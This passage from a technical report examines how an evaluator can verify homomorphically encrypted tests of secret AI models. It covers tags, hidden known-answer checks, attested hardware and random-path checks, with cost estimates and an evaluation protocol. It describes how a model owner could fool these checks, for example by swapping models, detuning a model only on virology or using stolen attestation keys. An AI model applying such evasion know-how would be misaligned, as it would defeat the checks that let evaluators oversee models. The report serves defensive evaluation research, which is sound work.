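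The evaluator has to decrypt a reply before checking its tag, which creates the same reaction oracle as computing a proof under encryption. Chatel and colleagues therefore assume that the server never learns whether a reply passed. They suggest that the client send a fixed number of requests, including some dummies, at regular intervals and then reset the system.

### Why tags cannot cover the owner's weights

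In the example, the evaluator could predict 23 and 15 only because it knew the weights. If the owner substitutes the weights (1, 3), the slots contain (11, 17, 19, 11). The copies still agree, and an evaluator who doesn't know the weights has no reason to expect 23 and 15 instead of 17 and 19.

Tagging the weights as well does not help. Making a tag requires knowing which slots hold challenges, which is secret, and an owner who knew this could alter the copies and leave the challenges alone. If the evaluator makes the tags instead, it sees the weights. Viand and colleagues consider this limit inherent, because only the client can generate a tag for a fresh message.

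Chatel and colleagues give examples with hidden weights, but a third party supplies the weights. In the genetic test, a medical institution encodes and encrypts the weights, and the server only computes on them. The patient knows only the weights' labels, which are enough to calculate the challenge values. In a model test, the model's owner would be both the institution and the server. A trusted intermediary could encode the weights, but it would have to see them, and anyone with the evaluator's key could decrypt the encoded weights. Conan's tags avoid this problem because the client and server create them together in an interactive protocol.

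### Known answers hidden among the tests

The evaluator can also mix into the test whole questions for which it already knows the registered model's answers. The owner sees only ciphertexts, so it cannot tell these check questions from the rest. A substitute that gives the same answer as the registered model on a share p of questions passes k independent checks with probability pᵏ.

| Agreement with the registered model | Chance of passing 100 checks | Checks needed to bring it below 1% |
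|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.00000002% | 21 |
| 95% | 0.6% | 90 |
| 99% | 37% | 459 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 4,603 |

Adding 100 checks to the 5,153-item benchmark that Rajore and colleagues ran would lengthen it by about 2%. Checks also catch an owner who runs the right model and then tampers with its output. If the owner replaces a random third of the answers to four-option questions with random choices, 75% of all answers stay the same, so the owner has a 0.3% chance of passing 20 checks.

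The reference answers must be the registered model's own answers, including its mistakes. Correct answers from a textbook are much weaker evidence, because a different model with similar accuracy would match them about as often. The evaluator therefore has to get answers from a secret model before there is a way to verify them. It could use full proofs for the check questions alone, run those questions on attested hardware, or ask a regulator with access to the weights to run the model and compare the weights with the commitment C.

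The owner must not see the check questions while this happens. An owner who knows them can store the right answers and test homomorphically whether each incoming question is a check question. The owner can then use the selection formula described earlier to return the stored answer to a check question and the substitute's answer to any other. Running the model on the regulator's own machine avoids this problem, as does a proof that covers the encrypted questions.

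The order of the questions matters too. Viand and colleagues describe a client who sends validation queries with known labels before moving on to real inputs, and note that the server could switch or degrade the model in between. The evaluator should therefore scatter the checks at random through the test and never reveal which items were checks.

The formula needs an accurate value for p, which depends on the questions. If the owner fine-tunes a copy of the model to fail only at virology, p may be 99.9% on general-knowledge checks but 50% on virology questions. The checks have to come from the same pool as the real questions, or the evaluator will measure agreement where the owner had no reason to cheat. Cheating is even harder to detect when a test's result depends on a few rare answers, because an owner who alters one reply in a thousand will usually miss every check.

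An honest owner can also fail the check. If the encrypted version of the model rounds its numbers differently from the version that produced the reference answers, its output may change when two options score almost equally. If the two versions agree on 99% of answers, an honest owner would pass all of 100 checks only 37% of the time. Allowing up to four mismatches cuts the chance of a false alarm to 0.3%, but a substitute model with 90% agreement then passes 2.4% of the time. It would be better to take the reference answers from the same converted model, using the same rule for choosing words.

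Known answers don't protect the secret key, because the evaluator must decrypt a reply before comparing it with the known answer, even if the reply is malformed. The earlier rules about reactions therefore still apply.

### FHE inside attested hardware

Attested hardware runs a program inside a protected area called a trusted execution environment, or enclave. If an evaluator sent unencrypted questions into the enclave, anyone who could read its memory would see them. If the enclave processes only FHE ciphertexts, the evaluator relies on the hardware for correctness and on the encryption for secrecy. *Achieving trustworthy Homomorphic Encryption by combining it with a Trusted Execution Environment*, by Drucker and Gueron, was an early proposal of this kind.

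*CHEX-MIX* (Natarajan, Loveless and colleagues, 2023) combines homomorphic encryption with an enclave for machine learning on a rented cloud server. The encryption hides the client's data, while the enclave hides the provider's model from the cloud company and protects the computation from tampering. With encryption alone, the provider would have to trust the server fully with the model.

Viand and colleagues reimplemented CHEX-MIX on Intel's SGX enclaves for the attested-hardware timings in their 2023 benchmark. To speed up batches of multiplications, the server did them outside the enclave, and the enclave then checked the products at a random point. This made the batches twice as fast, but the overhead on the medium circuit was still about 90.

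Later measurements suggest that much of the slowdown came from old hardware. In *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks*, Drean, Jepsen and colleagues (2024) point to first-generation SGX, which had only 128 MB of protected memory. On second-generation SGX, the benchmark's three circuits ran 3% to 15% slower than without protection, and on Amazon's Nitro enclaves they ran no slower.

Drean and colleagues also built a system of their own, Argos, for ordinary processors made since 2008. They started from the observation that an FHE server handles no secrets of the client, so the only secret left to steal is the key that signs the attestation. Software attacks have repeatedly extracted such keys by observing traces that one program leaves in hardware it shares with another, such as memory caches. Argos keeps the key in a trusted platform module (TPM), a separate security chip that shares no such hardware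 with the main processor. It works in five steps:

1. When the machine starts, the hardware records a hash of the security monitor, a small program that isolates the FHE software from the operating system.
2. The monitor hashes the FHE program and starts a transcript.
3. During the computation, the monitor adds a hash of every input and output to the transcript.
4. At the end, the TPM signs the transcript once.
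5. The client checks the signature, the hashes of the monitor and the program, and its own inputs. It decrypts the result only if everything matches.

Most attestation protocols require the client to verify the enclave before sending any data. Argos can leave verification to the end because the data stays encrypted throughout, so it needs only one signature. The average slowdown on the three circuits was 3%, excluding the signature. Signing takes 196 milliseconds, which is 44 times as long as the medium circuit itself but would be negligible in a test lasting hours.

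When the server supplies its own data, Drean and colleagues add a commitment to that data to the transcript and have the program reject values outside the permitted range. A model owner's weights could be handled this way. Argos doesn't hide the weights from the machine's owner, but it doesn't need to if that person also owns the model. The program would also have to mask the noise in its replies.

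The evaluator has to trust about 18,000 lines of monitor code, the FHE library and the application, all of which Drean and colleagues assume are free of bugs. The prototype ran on one thread of a 2017 desktop computer with 8 GB of memory, so its results are limited evidence of how the design would handle a large model.

### When the owner holds the machine

Argos protects against an attacker who controls the operating system, but Drean and colleagues exclude physical attacks and induced hardware faults from their threat model. This is a serious gap in a model test because the machine may be in the owner's building.

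In 2023, Viand and colleagues wrote that attestation had mostly resisted practical attacks. In October 2025, Seto, Duran and colleagues reported in *WireTap* that they had extracted an SGX attestation key from a server by recording the encrypted traffic between its processor and memory. Later that month, in *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extended the approach to newer memory, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Their targets included Intel's and AMD's current enclaves for whole virtual machines. They also showed that stolen keys undermine the attestation of Nvidia's graphics processors, on which large models usually run.

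Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to withstand physical attacks of this kind, and Intel advised customers to keep servers in physically secure places. That advice helps a cloud company protect its customers from intruders, but it does not help an evaluator when the possible attacker owns the building that houses the servers.

An owner with a stolen key can sign a transcript for any result, and the evaluator's checks will pass. The questions stay encrypted, but the owner can again send malformed replies and learn the secret key from the evaluator's reactions.

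Argos would resist the memory-recording attacks, since its signing key never enters main memory. But it leaves that memory unencrypted, so someone with access to the hardware might be able to change the program or its data after the monitor has hashed them. Moving the machine to a neutral data centre makes such tampering harder for the owner, but the centre's staff could then read the weights from memory. The owner would therefore need an enclave that also keeps the weights confidential, as in CHEX-MIX.

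### Random paths through a committed computation

Anchuri and colleagues propose spot checks on the computation itself. Their method applies to an ordinary, unencrypted run of a model whose weights the owner has already committed to. The owner also commits to the trace, meaning the output of every neuron in the network, using a hash tree. The check then runs backwards:

1. The verifier picks a random neuron in the output layer.
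2. The owner opens that neuron's value, the values of the neurons that feed into it and the weights on the connections.
3. The verifier recomputes the neuron's value from these numbers and compares.
4. The verifier picks one of the feeding neurons at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, until it reaches the input.

An earlier version checked single neurons anywhere in the network. It worked badly because similar models barely differ in their early layers, where a random check often lands. A path always includes the late layers and ends at an input that the owner cannot change.

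For Llama-2-7B, committing to the trace took 5.8 milliseconds, and the verifier needed about 12 milliseconds to check a path. zkLLM, which proves the entire computation, took 388 seconds to prove and 2.36 seconds to check on the same machine. The path proof is larger, at about 3.4 MB compared with 183 kB for zkLLM.

This guarantee, which Anchuri and colleagues call other-model soundness, is narrower than that of a full proof. The method detects an owner who runs a noticeably different model and commits to that model's real trace. They tested this on 25 text sequences with the base and fine-tuned chat versions of Llama-2-7B. The average discrepancy grew from about 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last. They also tried to forge a trace by adjusting the neuron values to fit the committed weights. Across about 3.5 million paths, the discrepancy never fell below 0.37.

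An owner who makes small, targeted changes is much harder to catch. If the widest layer has N neurons, a single path detects a change to one of them with probability at most 1/N, so in a layer of 4,096 the verifier would need about 18,900 paths for a 99% chance of detection. The output layer has the same weakness. Llama-2 scores 32,000 possible next tokens, and an owner who raises the score of a token that begins a refusal is caught only if a path starts at that token. Anchuri and colleagues leave full soundness for language models as an open problem.

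Each check also reveals real weights and neuron values to the verifier, so the method in its present form can't be used with a secret model. Anchuri and colleagues suggest proving in zero knowledge that the opened values satisfy the equations, which should still take far less work than proving the whole network.

For encrypted data, the owner can build the hash tree from ciphertexts, and each check would then cover one homomorphic operation instead of one neuron. These checks can be stricter because ciphertext operations are exact, so a step computed with the wrong weights would not match. Neuron values on ordinary hardware vary slightly through rounding, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences. But the evaluator could decrypt any ciphertext the owner opened, so the zero-knowledge proof would have to hide the ciphertexts too, and it would have to cover any bootstrapping on the path.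 A few random paths would also probably miss a key-stealing reply, which may need only one altered operation.

The method is better suited to checking, after the test, that a commercial service runs the registered model. Checking one or two paths for each ordinary question would soon expose a provider who routinely substitutes a cheaper model. The owner would have to either accept the leak or add the zero-knowledge layer.

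### Choosing a check

Only attested hardware covers both secret weights and the whole encrypted computation. Known answers are a good second check because they still work if someone steals the attestation key, as long as the reference answers came from a source other than that hardware.

| Method | What the evaluator must trust or assume | Secret weights | Chance of catching a cheat | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
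| Homomorphic tags | The owner never learns whether a reply passed | No | Near certain | From almost nothing to about 80 times the server's computing time |
| Known answers | The reference answers are genuine and the owner cannot recognise the checks | Yes | 1 − pᵏ for a substitute with agreement p | 2% more items for 100 checks in 5,153, plus the reference answers |
| Attested hardware | The manufacturer, the attested software and whoever has access to the machine | Yes, with a commitment | Near certain unless someone breaks the hardware or steals its key | About 3% on small circuits with Argos, plus 0.2 s per signature |
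| Random paths | The owner runs a whole substitute model and does not make small, targeted changes | Not without added zero-knowledge proofs | High for a different model, at most 1/N per path for one altered neuron | Milliseconds and 3.4 MB per check, on unencrypted data only |

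## What verification costs for a real model

Attested hardware adds a few per cent overhead to an encrypted computation, at least on small circuits. A cryptographic proof adds far more. Published measurements cover either encrypted models without a proof or proofs of unencrypted models, so anyone who wants both for a language model has to estimate the combined overhead.

### The plain run

A model with 8 billion parameters, such as Llama-3-8B, performs about 16 billion operations per token, because it uses nearly every weight in one multiplication and one addition. For a test of 1,000 questions with 200-token answers, generating the answers takes about 3.2 × 10¹⁵ operations. A data-centre GPU performs hundreds of trillions of operations per second, so the plain run takes minutes at most and costs less than a dollar.

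### Running the model under encryption

A language model processes the whole prompt at once but generates its answer one token at a time. Encryption makes generating the answer much slower than processing the prompt.

*TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a compiler that turns CKKS programs into code for one or more GPUs. On one A100 GPU, Llama-3-8B processed 128 encrypted input tokens in 156.7 seconds, or 1.2 seconds per token. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) focuses on generating tokens. Adding up separate timings for each part of the same model on an A100 gave 1.61 minutes per new token, about 80 times as long as processing an input token. Each multiplication by a weight and each bootstrapping can serve many input tokens at once, but a token generated alone needs all of these operations for itself. Bootstrapping accounted for 59% of the time in each layer.

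Running time depends on software as much as on model size. Galanopoulos, Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model*, ran DNAGPT, a DNA classifier with 0.1 billion parameters, on a single 103-token input. The run took 43 times as long as Llama-3-8B in TurboFHE on similar hardware, although DNAGPT is about an eightieth of the size. The server computed only the linear steps. For the other steps, the key holder decrypted intermediate values, did the calculation and re-encrypted the results, more than 10,000 times in all. A version that did not rely on the key holder ran out of memory on an 80 GB GPU. The key holder can recover the weights from the intermediate values by ordinary regression, so the owner of a secret model could not use this method.

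Fan, Chen and colleagues published their code with *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (2026), but it ran about four times slower than TurboFHE on the same type of GPU. The paper's accuracy table still has placeholders for the encrypted model's results. Without encryption, the polynomial approximations alone raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 12.67 to 12.79.

| Model | Task | Hardware | Time | Source |
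|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNAGPT, 0.1 billion parameters | Classify 103 tokens | One A100-class GPU | 6,683 s | Galanopoulos and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B | Read 128 tokens | One H100 | 366.4 s | Fan and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B | Read 128 tokens | One H100 | 94.5 s | You and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B | Read 128 tokens | Eight H100s | 25.3 s | You and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B | Write one token | One A100 | 96.6 s | Yu and colleagues |

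None of these times includes checking the server's work. Some also leave out work needed to keep the model secret. In Fan and colleagues' system, for example, the client looks up each token's vector and then encrypts it, so the client needs a copy of the model's embedding table. In Llama-3-8B, that table contains about 525 million weights. An owner who wants to keep them secret would have to do the lookup under encryption.

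### Memory and traffic

Llama-3-8B's weights take up about 16 GB in a 16-bit format. To multiply a ciphertext by weights, the owner must first encode them as polynomials with very large coefficients. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) puts the memory needed for the whole encrypted computation at 112 terabytes. Their system uses repetition in the encoded weights to cut this about 100-fold without losing information. The keys for ciphertext maintenance typically take another 10 to 50 GB. Fan and colleagues encode weights as they need them, which kept their peak GPU memory to 58.9 GiB.

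The model also stores intermediate values for every earlier token in a key-value cache. Yu and colleagues measured about 17 GB of encrypted cache for 1,024 tokens. At that rate, a 128-token question with a 200-token answer would need about 5.4 GB, and 1,000 such exchanges at once would need about 5.4 TB.

Traffic depends on who chooses each new token. If the evaluator chooses, the owner has to send it encrypted scores for all 128,256 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary, and the evaluator then encrypts its choice and sends it back. With Yu and colleagues' settings, this takes about 13 MB per token, or 2.6 terabytes for the test. The evaluator also learns more about the model's behaviour from the scores than it would from the chosen tokens alone. The owner can avoid this exchange by choosing the token under encryption, but then has to compare more than 100,000 encrypted scores.

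Smaller ciphertexts would reduce the traffic. In *Bootstrapping is All You Need*, Xiao, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) merge other operations into the bootstrapping step, so each ciphertext needs less room for noise. This cut the communication for one encrypted transformer run from 48.3 to 16.1 MB and nearly halved the running time.

Proofs could take up more bandwidth than the ciphertexts. Peshawaria and colleagues report that Laminate's smaller proofs are 52–54 MB, so a separate proof for each of 200,000 tokens would add more than 10 terabytes.

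### An estimate for 1,000 questions

Suppose every question has 128 tokens and every answer has 200. A fixed answer length keeps the owner from learning when the model stopped.

At 96.6 seconds per token, writing 200,000 tokens one by one takes 224 days on one A100. The owner might greatly reduce this time by processing many questions together. The evaluator encrypts all the questions under the same key, so the owner can pack tokens from different questions into the same ciphertexts and multiply them by each weight at once. If writing then became as efficient as reading, the test would take 328,000 × 0.74 seconds, or 2.8 days on one H100. This estimate is optimistic because each question still needs its own key-value cache.

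The table applies Laminate's integrity overhead to both cases. The lowest figure in its benchmark was 10 and the highest 33.

| | One answer at a time (A100) | Many answers together (H100) |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted run without a proof | 224 GPU-days | 2.8 GPU-days |
| With an overhead of 10 | 2,240 GPU-days | 28 GPU-days |
| With an overhead of 33 | 7,400 GPU-days | 92 GPU-days |

The estimate therefore runs from 28 GPU-days to about 20 GPU-years. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, that costs roughly $1,700 to $440,000. With 100 GPUs in parallel, the test would take between seven hours and two and a half months.

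Packing questions together changes the result by a factor of 80, but the result depends most on the assumption that Laminate's overhead would apply to a language model at all. Viand and colleagues measured a 45,000-fold overhead for Groth16, even on a tiny circuit. At that overhead, the 224 GPU-days would become more than 27,000 GPU-years.

### Why a matching gate count is not enough

Laminate's benchmark circuits had 2³⁴ (17.2 billion) gates, slightly more than the 16 billion operations per token, but gate count doesn't capture most of what makes a language model's evaluation hard to prove.

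One omission is circuit depth. In Fan and colleagues' version of Llama-3-8B, the polynomials for the non-linear steps have a total multiplicative depth of 1,290 across the 32 layers, so the owner has to bootstrap repeatedly to evaluate them. A deeper circuit also requires more rounds of GKR, the proof system inside Laminate, which makes the proof longer.

The 16 billion operations also cover only the multiplications by weights and the accompanying additions. The model must also multiply encrypted values by each other in attention, and compute exponentials, divisions and square roots. Proofs of unencrypted models usually handle such functions with lookup tables. Solberg (2026) counts about 700 billion lookups in *Sable*, a proof system of this kind, when a 32-billion-parameter model processes 16,384 tokens, or about 43 million per token. An owner who computes the proof under encryption cannot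 read the values, and so cannot simply look them up in a table.

The estimate also multiplies a time from one encryption scheme by an overhead from another. All the encrypted Llama measurements above use CKKS, while Laminate requires the exact arithmetic of BGV or BFV. An exact encrypted version might run much more slowly, and it would be a slightly different model because it would compute with whole numbers. Solberg's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions, and its perplexity was 8.3% higher. Whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard benchmarks.

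Finally, the estimate leaves out the extra work of hiding the weights from the evaluator, which Laminate's benchmark does not measure.

### Opening the weight commitment

The owner has to commit to the weights only once. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which covers proofs of training, likewise notes that later audits can reuse the commitment to the released weights, while each audit needs new commitments to intermediate values.

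With Artemis, opening the commitment to an 8-billion-parameter model takes about as much arithmetic as processing one token, and the weights are unencrypted. Even if the owner opened the commitment again for every token, the work would be small compared with running the model under encryption.

The number of openings is a bigger concern. Solberg estimates that proofs without zero knowledge would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 openings, and a test with one proof per token would need 200,000. Anthropic's FlashProve uses a hiding commitment, but according to Solberg it can serve at most 688,127 batches of proofs before the owner must replace it. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a commitment with no such limit, which the owner opens inside each proof without showing the opened values. An owner can also reduce the number of openings by proving a whole answer at once.

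### Proofs without encryption

Proving is much faster if the owner is allowed to read the questions. Sable took 92.5 seconds on one RTX PRO 6000 GPU to prove that Qwen2.5-32B had processed 4,096 tokens correctly. Across Solberg's tests, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. That multiple is larger than Laminate's, but it applies to an unencrypted run of about two seconds rather than an encrypted run of many hours. The proof was 134.8 MiB, and checking it took 19 seconds on one processor core. Sable does not hide the weights, so it suits open models.

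FlashProve does hide them. Solberg reports that it generates proofs for Llama 4 Maverick at about 111 tokens per second on one H100, using batches of 24 windows of 1,024 tokens each. The model has 400 billion parameters but uses only 16 billion for each token. If each of the 1,000 questions took up one window, the proofs would take about 2.6 hours. By default, each proof checks only the next token after the window. An optional setting covers every token of a stored reply, but it accepts some tokens that were not the model's first choice.

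These systems prove a result for secret weights or a large model, but they cannot hide the test from the model's owner. They are therefore useful for a test that the evaluator is about to retire, or for a public benchmark on which an owner wants to prove its model's score.

### Private tests of open models

If the weights are public, the evaluator can keep the questions secret without FHE. Gupta, Katz and Miers (2026), in *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference*, divide the work between two servers. Neither learns the questions as long as the two do not collude, and the client can detect a false result even if both are malicious. The servers do no more work than in an ordinary run. The client needs 179 MB of storage to use Llama 2-70B, compared with 140 GB to run it locally. Gupta and colleagues report that the method is 11 to 14 times faster than SIGMA, an earlier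 private system that does not verify results.

Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026), in *Maverick*, need only one server. Their system, which is unrelated to the Llama model of the same name, outsources the multiplications of matrices by vectors and leaves the non-linear steps to the client. Suppose the matrix has the rows (3, 2) and (1, 4), and the server claims that multiplying it by (2, 3) gives (12, 14). The client can check this as follows:

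1. It picks random numbers, say 1 and 5, and combines the rows: 1×(3, 2) + 5×(1, 4) = (8, 22).
2. It multiplies the combined row by the input: 8×2 + 22×3 = 82.
3. It combines the server's answers in the same way: 1×12 + 5×14 = 82.

If the server had claimed (13, 14), the last step would have given 83. But combining all the rows takes as much work as the multiplication itself, so Merbaum and colleagues choose random numbers that are mostly zero. They use an error-correcting code to spread any mistake over many positions, so that the few non-zero numbers will probably reveal it. Anyone can prepare the encoded matrix in advance, because the weights are public.

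To hide the questions, the client adds a random mask to each input and removes its effect from the result. Each multiplication then takes a round trip, so client and server need a very fast connection. With Qwen2.5-72B on H200 GPUs, the client's work took 19 to 27 milliseconds per token, excluding mask preparation, or between 1 and 1.5 hours for 200,000 tokens.

An owner could not use Maverick for a secret model, because the evaluator needs the encoded weights and also sees the values between layers. MOSAIC, a concurrent system, hides the model from the outside server, but it does not verify results, and its trusted side handles the model and the questions together. If the model is open, an evaluator with enough GPUs has little need for these systems, since it can run the test on its own machines.

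| System | Largest model tested | Secret questions | Secret weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sable (Solberg) | 32 billion parameters | No | No |
| FlashProve | 400 billion | No | Yes |
| Two servers (Gupta and colleagues) | 70 billion | Yes, unless the servers collude | No |
| Maverick with masks (Merbaum and colleagues) | 72 billion | Yes | No |

### Shorter answers, smaller models and batches

An evaluator who needs both kinds of secrecy can save the most GPU time by requesting shorter answers. In a multiple-choice test, the model reads the question and produces a single token. At 94.5 seconds per question, 1,000 questions of 128 tokens take 26 hours on one H100 without a proof, compared with 224 GPU-days for 200-token answers written one at a time. Each question also requires only one exchange, and the cache doesn't grow.

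A classifier needs even less compute. In tests by You et al., BERT-Base, a 110-million-parameter language model often used for classification, took 15 seconds to run on one H100. A thousand inputs would take about four hours, or between 42 and 138 hours with Laminate's overhead.

Batching can help, but old software can cancel the benefit. *MOAI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) packs many inputs into each ciphertext and reports an average of 2.36 minutes per BERT-Base input on a single GPU. A ciphertext with 32,768 slots has room for 256 inputs of 128 tokens, so a full batch would take about ten hours. TurboFHE processed single inputs about nine times faster than *MOAI*'s average, although on a different GPU.

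### Proving a random sample

The owner can send all 1,000 encrypted replies and then prove only those the evaluator picks at random. The owner has to commit to its replies before it learns the sample, and the evaluator should choose the sample before decrypting anything, so that the choice reveals nothing about the contents.

The odds are the same as with known answers. If the owner falsified 5% of the replies, a sample of 90 would miss all of them about 1% of the time. Changing 5% of the replies can move the score by at most five percentage points, so the evaluator can choose the sample size based on how accurate the score has to be. One failed proof should invalidate the whole test, since an owner who could try again would eventually get a sample that missed every falsified reply.

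Song applies the same principle within a single unencrypted reply by proving a random sample of the computation's steps. A hash of the committed data determines which steps are proved, so no verifier has to be online. But the provider can keep changing the data until the hash selects only steps that the provider computed honestly. To allow for 2⁶⁴ such attempts, Song requires 105 sampled steps to detect a provider that falsifies half the computation. If an evaluator chose the steps live, seven would be enough to detect the same cheating with 99% probability. Song's guarantee does not cover cheating below a set threshold, which is half of the computation by default.

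Checking only a sample of the replies does little to protect the evaluator's key. If one reply in 1,000 is malformed, a sample of 90 has a 91% chance of missing it, so the evaluator still has to hide how it reacts to the decrypted replies.

For the multiple-choice test, the encrypted run takes 26 GPU-hours. Rerunning 90 questions with a proof would take another 24 to 78 GPU-hours at Laminate's overhead, for a total of about two to four GPU-days. This estimate still depends on the untested assumption that the overhead carries over to a language model.

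### Faster hardware

GPUs have already brought the largest speedup. Yu and colleagues' code ran 158 times faster on an A100 GPU than on a server processor, where one token would have taken more than four hours.

Eight H100s read a single question only 3.7 times as fast as one H100, because the GPUs spend time exchanging data and waiting for each other. A test has many independent questions, so the owner should give each GPU its own questions wherever the model fits on one GPU.

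Engineers have also designed chips specifically for FHE. Jayashankar and colleagues report that their GPU system matches one such design, CraterLake, and comes within a factor of 4.4 of Cinnamon, which combines several chips. They consider these chips currently impractical for widespread use because they require advanced, expensive manufacturing. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes similar efforts to speed up ordinary proof systems with GPUs and custom chips. An owner who proves facts about ciphertexts would need both kinds of accelerator. If the owner instead computes the proof under encryption, most of the prover's work is homomorphic, so an FHE chip would speed up both the model and the proof.

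## Running a verifiable encrypted evaluation and checking its result

An encrypted run with proofs can take days or even years of GPU time, so before it starts, the evaluator and the owner should settle anything that could void the result. In the procedure below, the owner proves facts about the ciphertexts, so the evaluator can check every reply before decrypting it.

### The procedure

1. Both sides sign a specification that fixes the architecture, the number format, the polynomials that replace the activation functions, the answer length, the rule for choosing words and the marking rule. Each side compiles the proof system's constraints from it separately and keeps the source code and a hash of the result. An evaluator who simply accepts the owner's compiled file may end up checking proofs about a different computation. If the file is wrong, the two hashes will differ.
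2. The owner registers the commitment C to the weights, with a date, and keeps the weights and the commitment randomness. The evaluator registers its own commitment to the questions and answer key. The two sides then rehearse on public questions, where badly converted weights will show up as too many differences from the original model's answers. A commitment dated after the first ciphertext went out voids the test, because the owner could have chosen weights to suit the ciphertexts.
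3. The evaluator generates new FHE keys, keeps the secret key on a machine with no network connection and sends the owner the public ones. If the proof system needs a trusted setup, the two sides run it together. A list of key fingerprints from earlier rounds will expose accidental reuse.
4. The evaluator shuffles the questions, mixes in some with known answers and encrypts each one afresh. It keeps the ciphertexts and a secret list matching them to the questions. A faulty random-number generator can ruin this step. If two ciphertexts share the same random polynomial A, the owner can subtract one from the other, which cancels the key and leaves the difference between the two questions plus a little noise. The evaluator can catch this by comparing the A parts before sending anything.
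5. The owner runs the model, proves each reply and sends everything by an agreed deadline. If its software attaches a reply to the wrong question, the proof fails. The owner keeps the encrypted questions and the masking randomness, so that it can produce new proofs if someone later finds a flaw in the proof system.
6. The evaluator checks all the proofs against its own copies of C, the constraints and the encrypted questions. A program that reads these values from the owner's files instead will accept a valid proof about other questions or other weights, and its output will look normal. Swapping the files for two questions during the rehearsal exposes this mistake, because a correct program rejects both.
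7. Only then does the evaluator decrypt and mark the replies. A second person marks them again using the registered answer key, and a different total points to an error or to a marking rule that changed along the way. The evaluator must also keep quiet about garbled answers. Knabenhans and colleagues point out that a computation with too little room for noise can make the client's behaviour depend on the secret key even if the server is honest.
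8. The evaluator publishes the total, C, the hash of the specification, the software versions, the security parameters and the number of proofs it checked. It stores the retired secret key so that an auditor can repeat the decryption. If the published record leaves out C, any reader can see that nothing connects the score to a particular model.

### An error budget

Suppose the test has 10,000 replies, each with its own proof, and a false proof passes with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The chance that at least one false proof passes is at most the sum of the individual chances, 10,000 × 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Since 10,000 is less than 2¹⁴, this sum is below 2⁻⁸⁶, or about 1 in 8 × 10²⁵.

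This calculation assumes the owner gets one attempt at each proof. Under the Fiat–Shamir transform, the owner produces the challenges on its own machine and can discard failed attempts. Song's design for unencrypted models accounted for 2⁶⁴ attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the chance that at least one succeeds is at most 2⁻³⁶, or about 1 in 69 billion.

If the evaluator supplies the challenges live, 60-bit soundness seems adequate, because the chance of accepting any false proof among 10,000 is below 2⁻⁴⁶. If the owner can make attempts privately, however, 2⁶⁰ attempts would be expected to produce about one false proof that passes, and a large company could afford that many hash computations. The usual remedy is to repeat each proof with new challenges. Two independent runs reduce the error to 2⁻¹²⁰ per reply and to less than 2⁻¹⁰⁶ for the whole test.

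Repeating a proof can add much less security under Fiat–Shamir if the protocol has several rounds. The owner may be able to cheat one copy in the first round and the other in the second, searching for each lucky challenge separately. That would take about 2⁶¹ attempts instead of 2¹²⁰. An evaluator who cannot send live challenges should therefore choose parameters that make a single proof secure enough.

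The budget must also allow for accidental failures. If decryption garbles one reply in a million, a run of 10,000 replies has a 1% chance of containing at least one garbled reply, which the evaluator might mistake for cheating. A failure rate of 2⁻⁴⁰ per reply reduces that chance to about 1 in 100 million.

### Missing constraints

These figures describe the protocol on paper, and the software may not match it. In *SoK*, Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues (2024) collected 141 vulnerabilities in real SNARK systems from audit reports, public disclosures and bug trackers. Of these, 124 broke soundness, 14 broke completeness and 3 broke zero knowledge.

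Developers made 99 of the 141 mistakes in the constraints, and 95 of those left the constraints too weak. The table lists the causes, with examples of how each could affect an encrypted test.

| Cause | Cases | Possible example in an encrypted test |
|---|---|---|
| Logic translated wrongly into constraints | 32 | A square-root check accepts −3 as well as 3 |
| Unchecked inputs | 25 | The owner uses weights outside the safe range |
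| A value computed but never constrained | 14 | The owner replaces an intermediate ciphertext |
| A component reused where it does not fit | 9 | A range check written for one prime runs with another |
| Overflow in modular arithmetic | 8 | The false quotient 4,099 in the earlier reduction example |
| Other | 7 | A value that should be public stays private |

A missing constraint is easy to overlook because honest proofs pass with or without it. The counts come from published flaws, so they may over-represent the kinds auditors know how to spot. Many of the reports also lacked a working exploit.

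Automated testing has since found more flaws in zkVMs, the systems that prove a processor ran a given program. *Arguzz* (Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2025) tested six zkVMs and found 11 bugs in three of them. Earlier audits had missed one of the bugs, in RISC Zero, which earned a $50,000 bounty. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) reports 14 previously unknown flaws in production zkVMs, all of which the developers have confirmed and fixed.

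### A compromised setup

In a zero-knowledge system such as Groth16, anyone who has the secret numbers from the trusted setup can forge proofs that look exactly like honest ones, so the evaluator cannot detect a compromised setup by examining proofs. The evaluator has to contribute its own random numbers to the setup, destroy them and keep a record of every contribution.

The setup procedure can also be wrong. ZKV describes a flaw discovered in 2018 in Zcash, a private digital currency, that could have let anyone produce false proofs. It came from a mistake in the setup described in the original research paper. Chaliasos and colleagues knew of no publicly disclosed malicious attack on a SNARK system when they did their survey. But by March 2026, attackers had exploited a misconfigured Groth16 verifier at the cryptocurrency project FoomCash, according to Rekt News' *Default Settings*.

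*Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri, 2025) lists five properties that a proof system needs for validating AI. One is a transparent setup, which has no secret numbers to steal.

### A faulty Fiat–Shamir step

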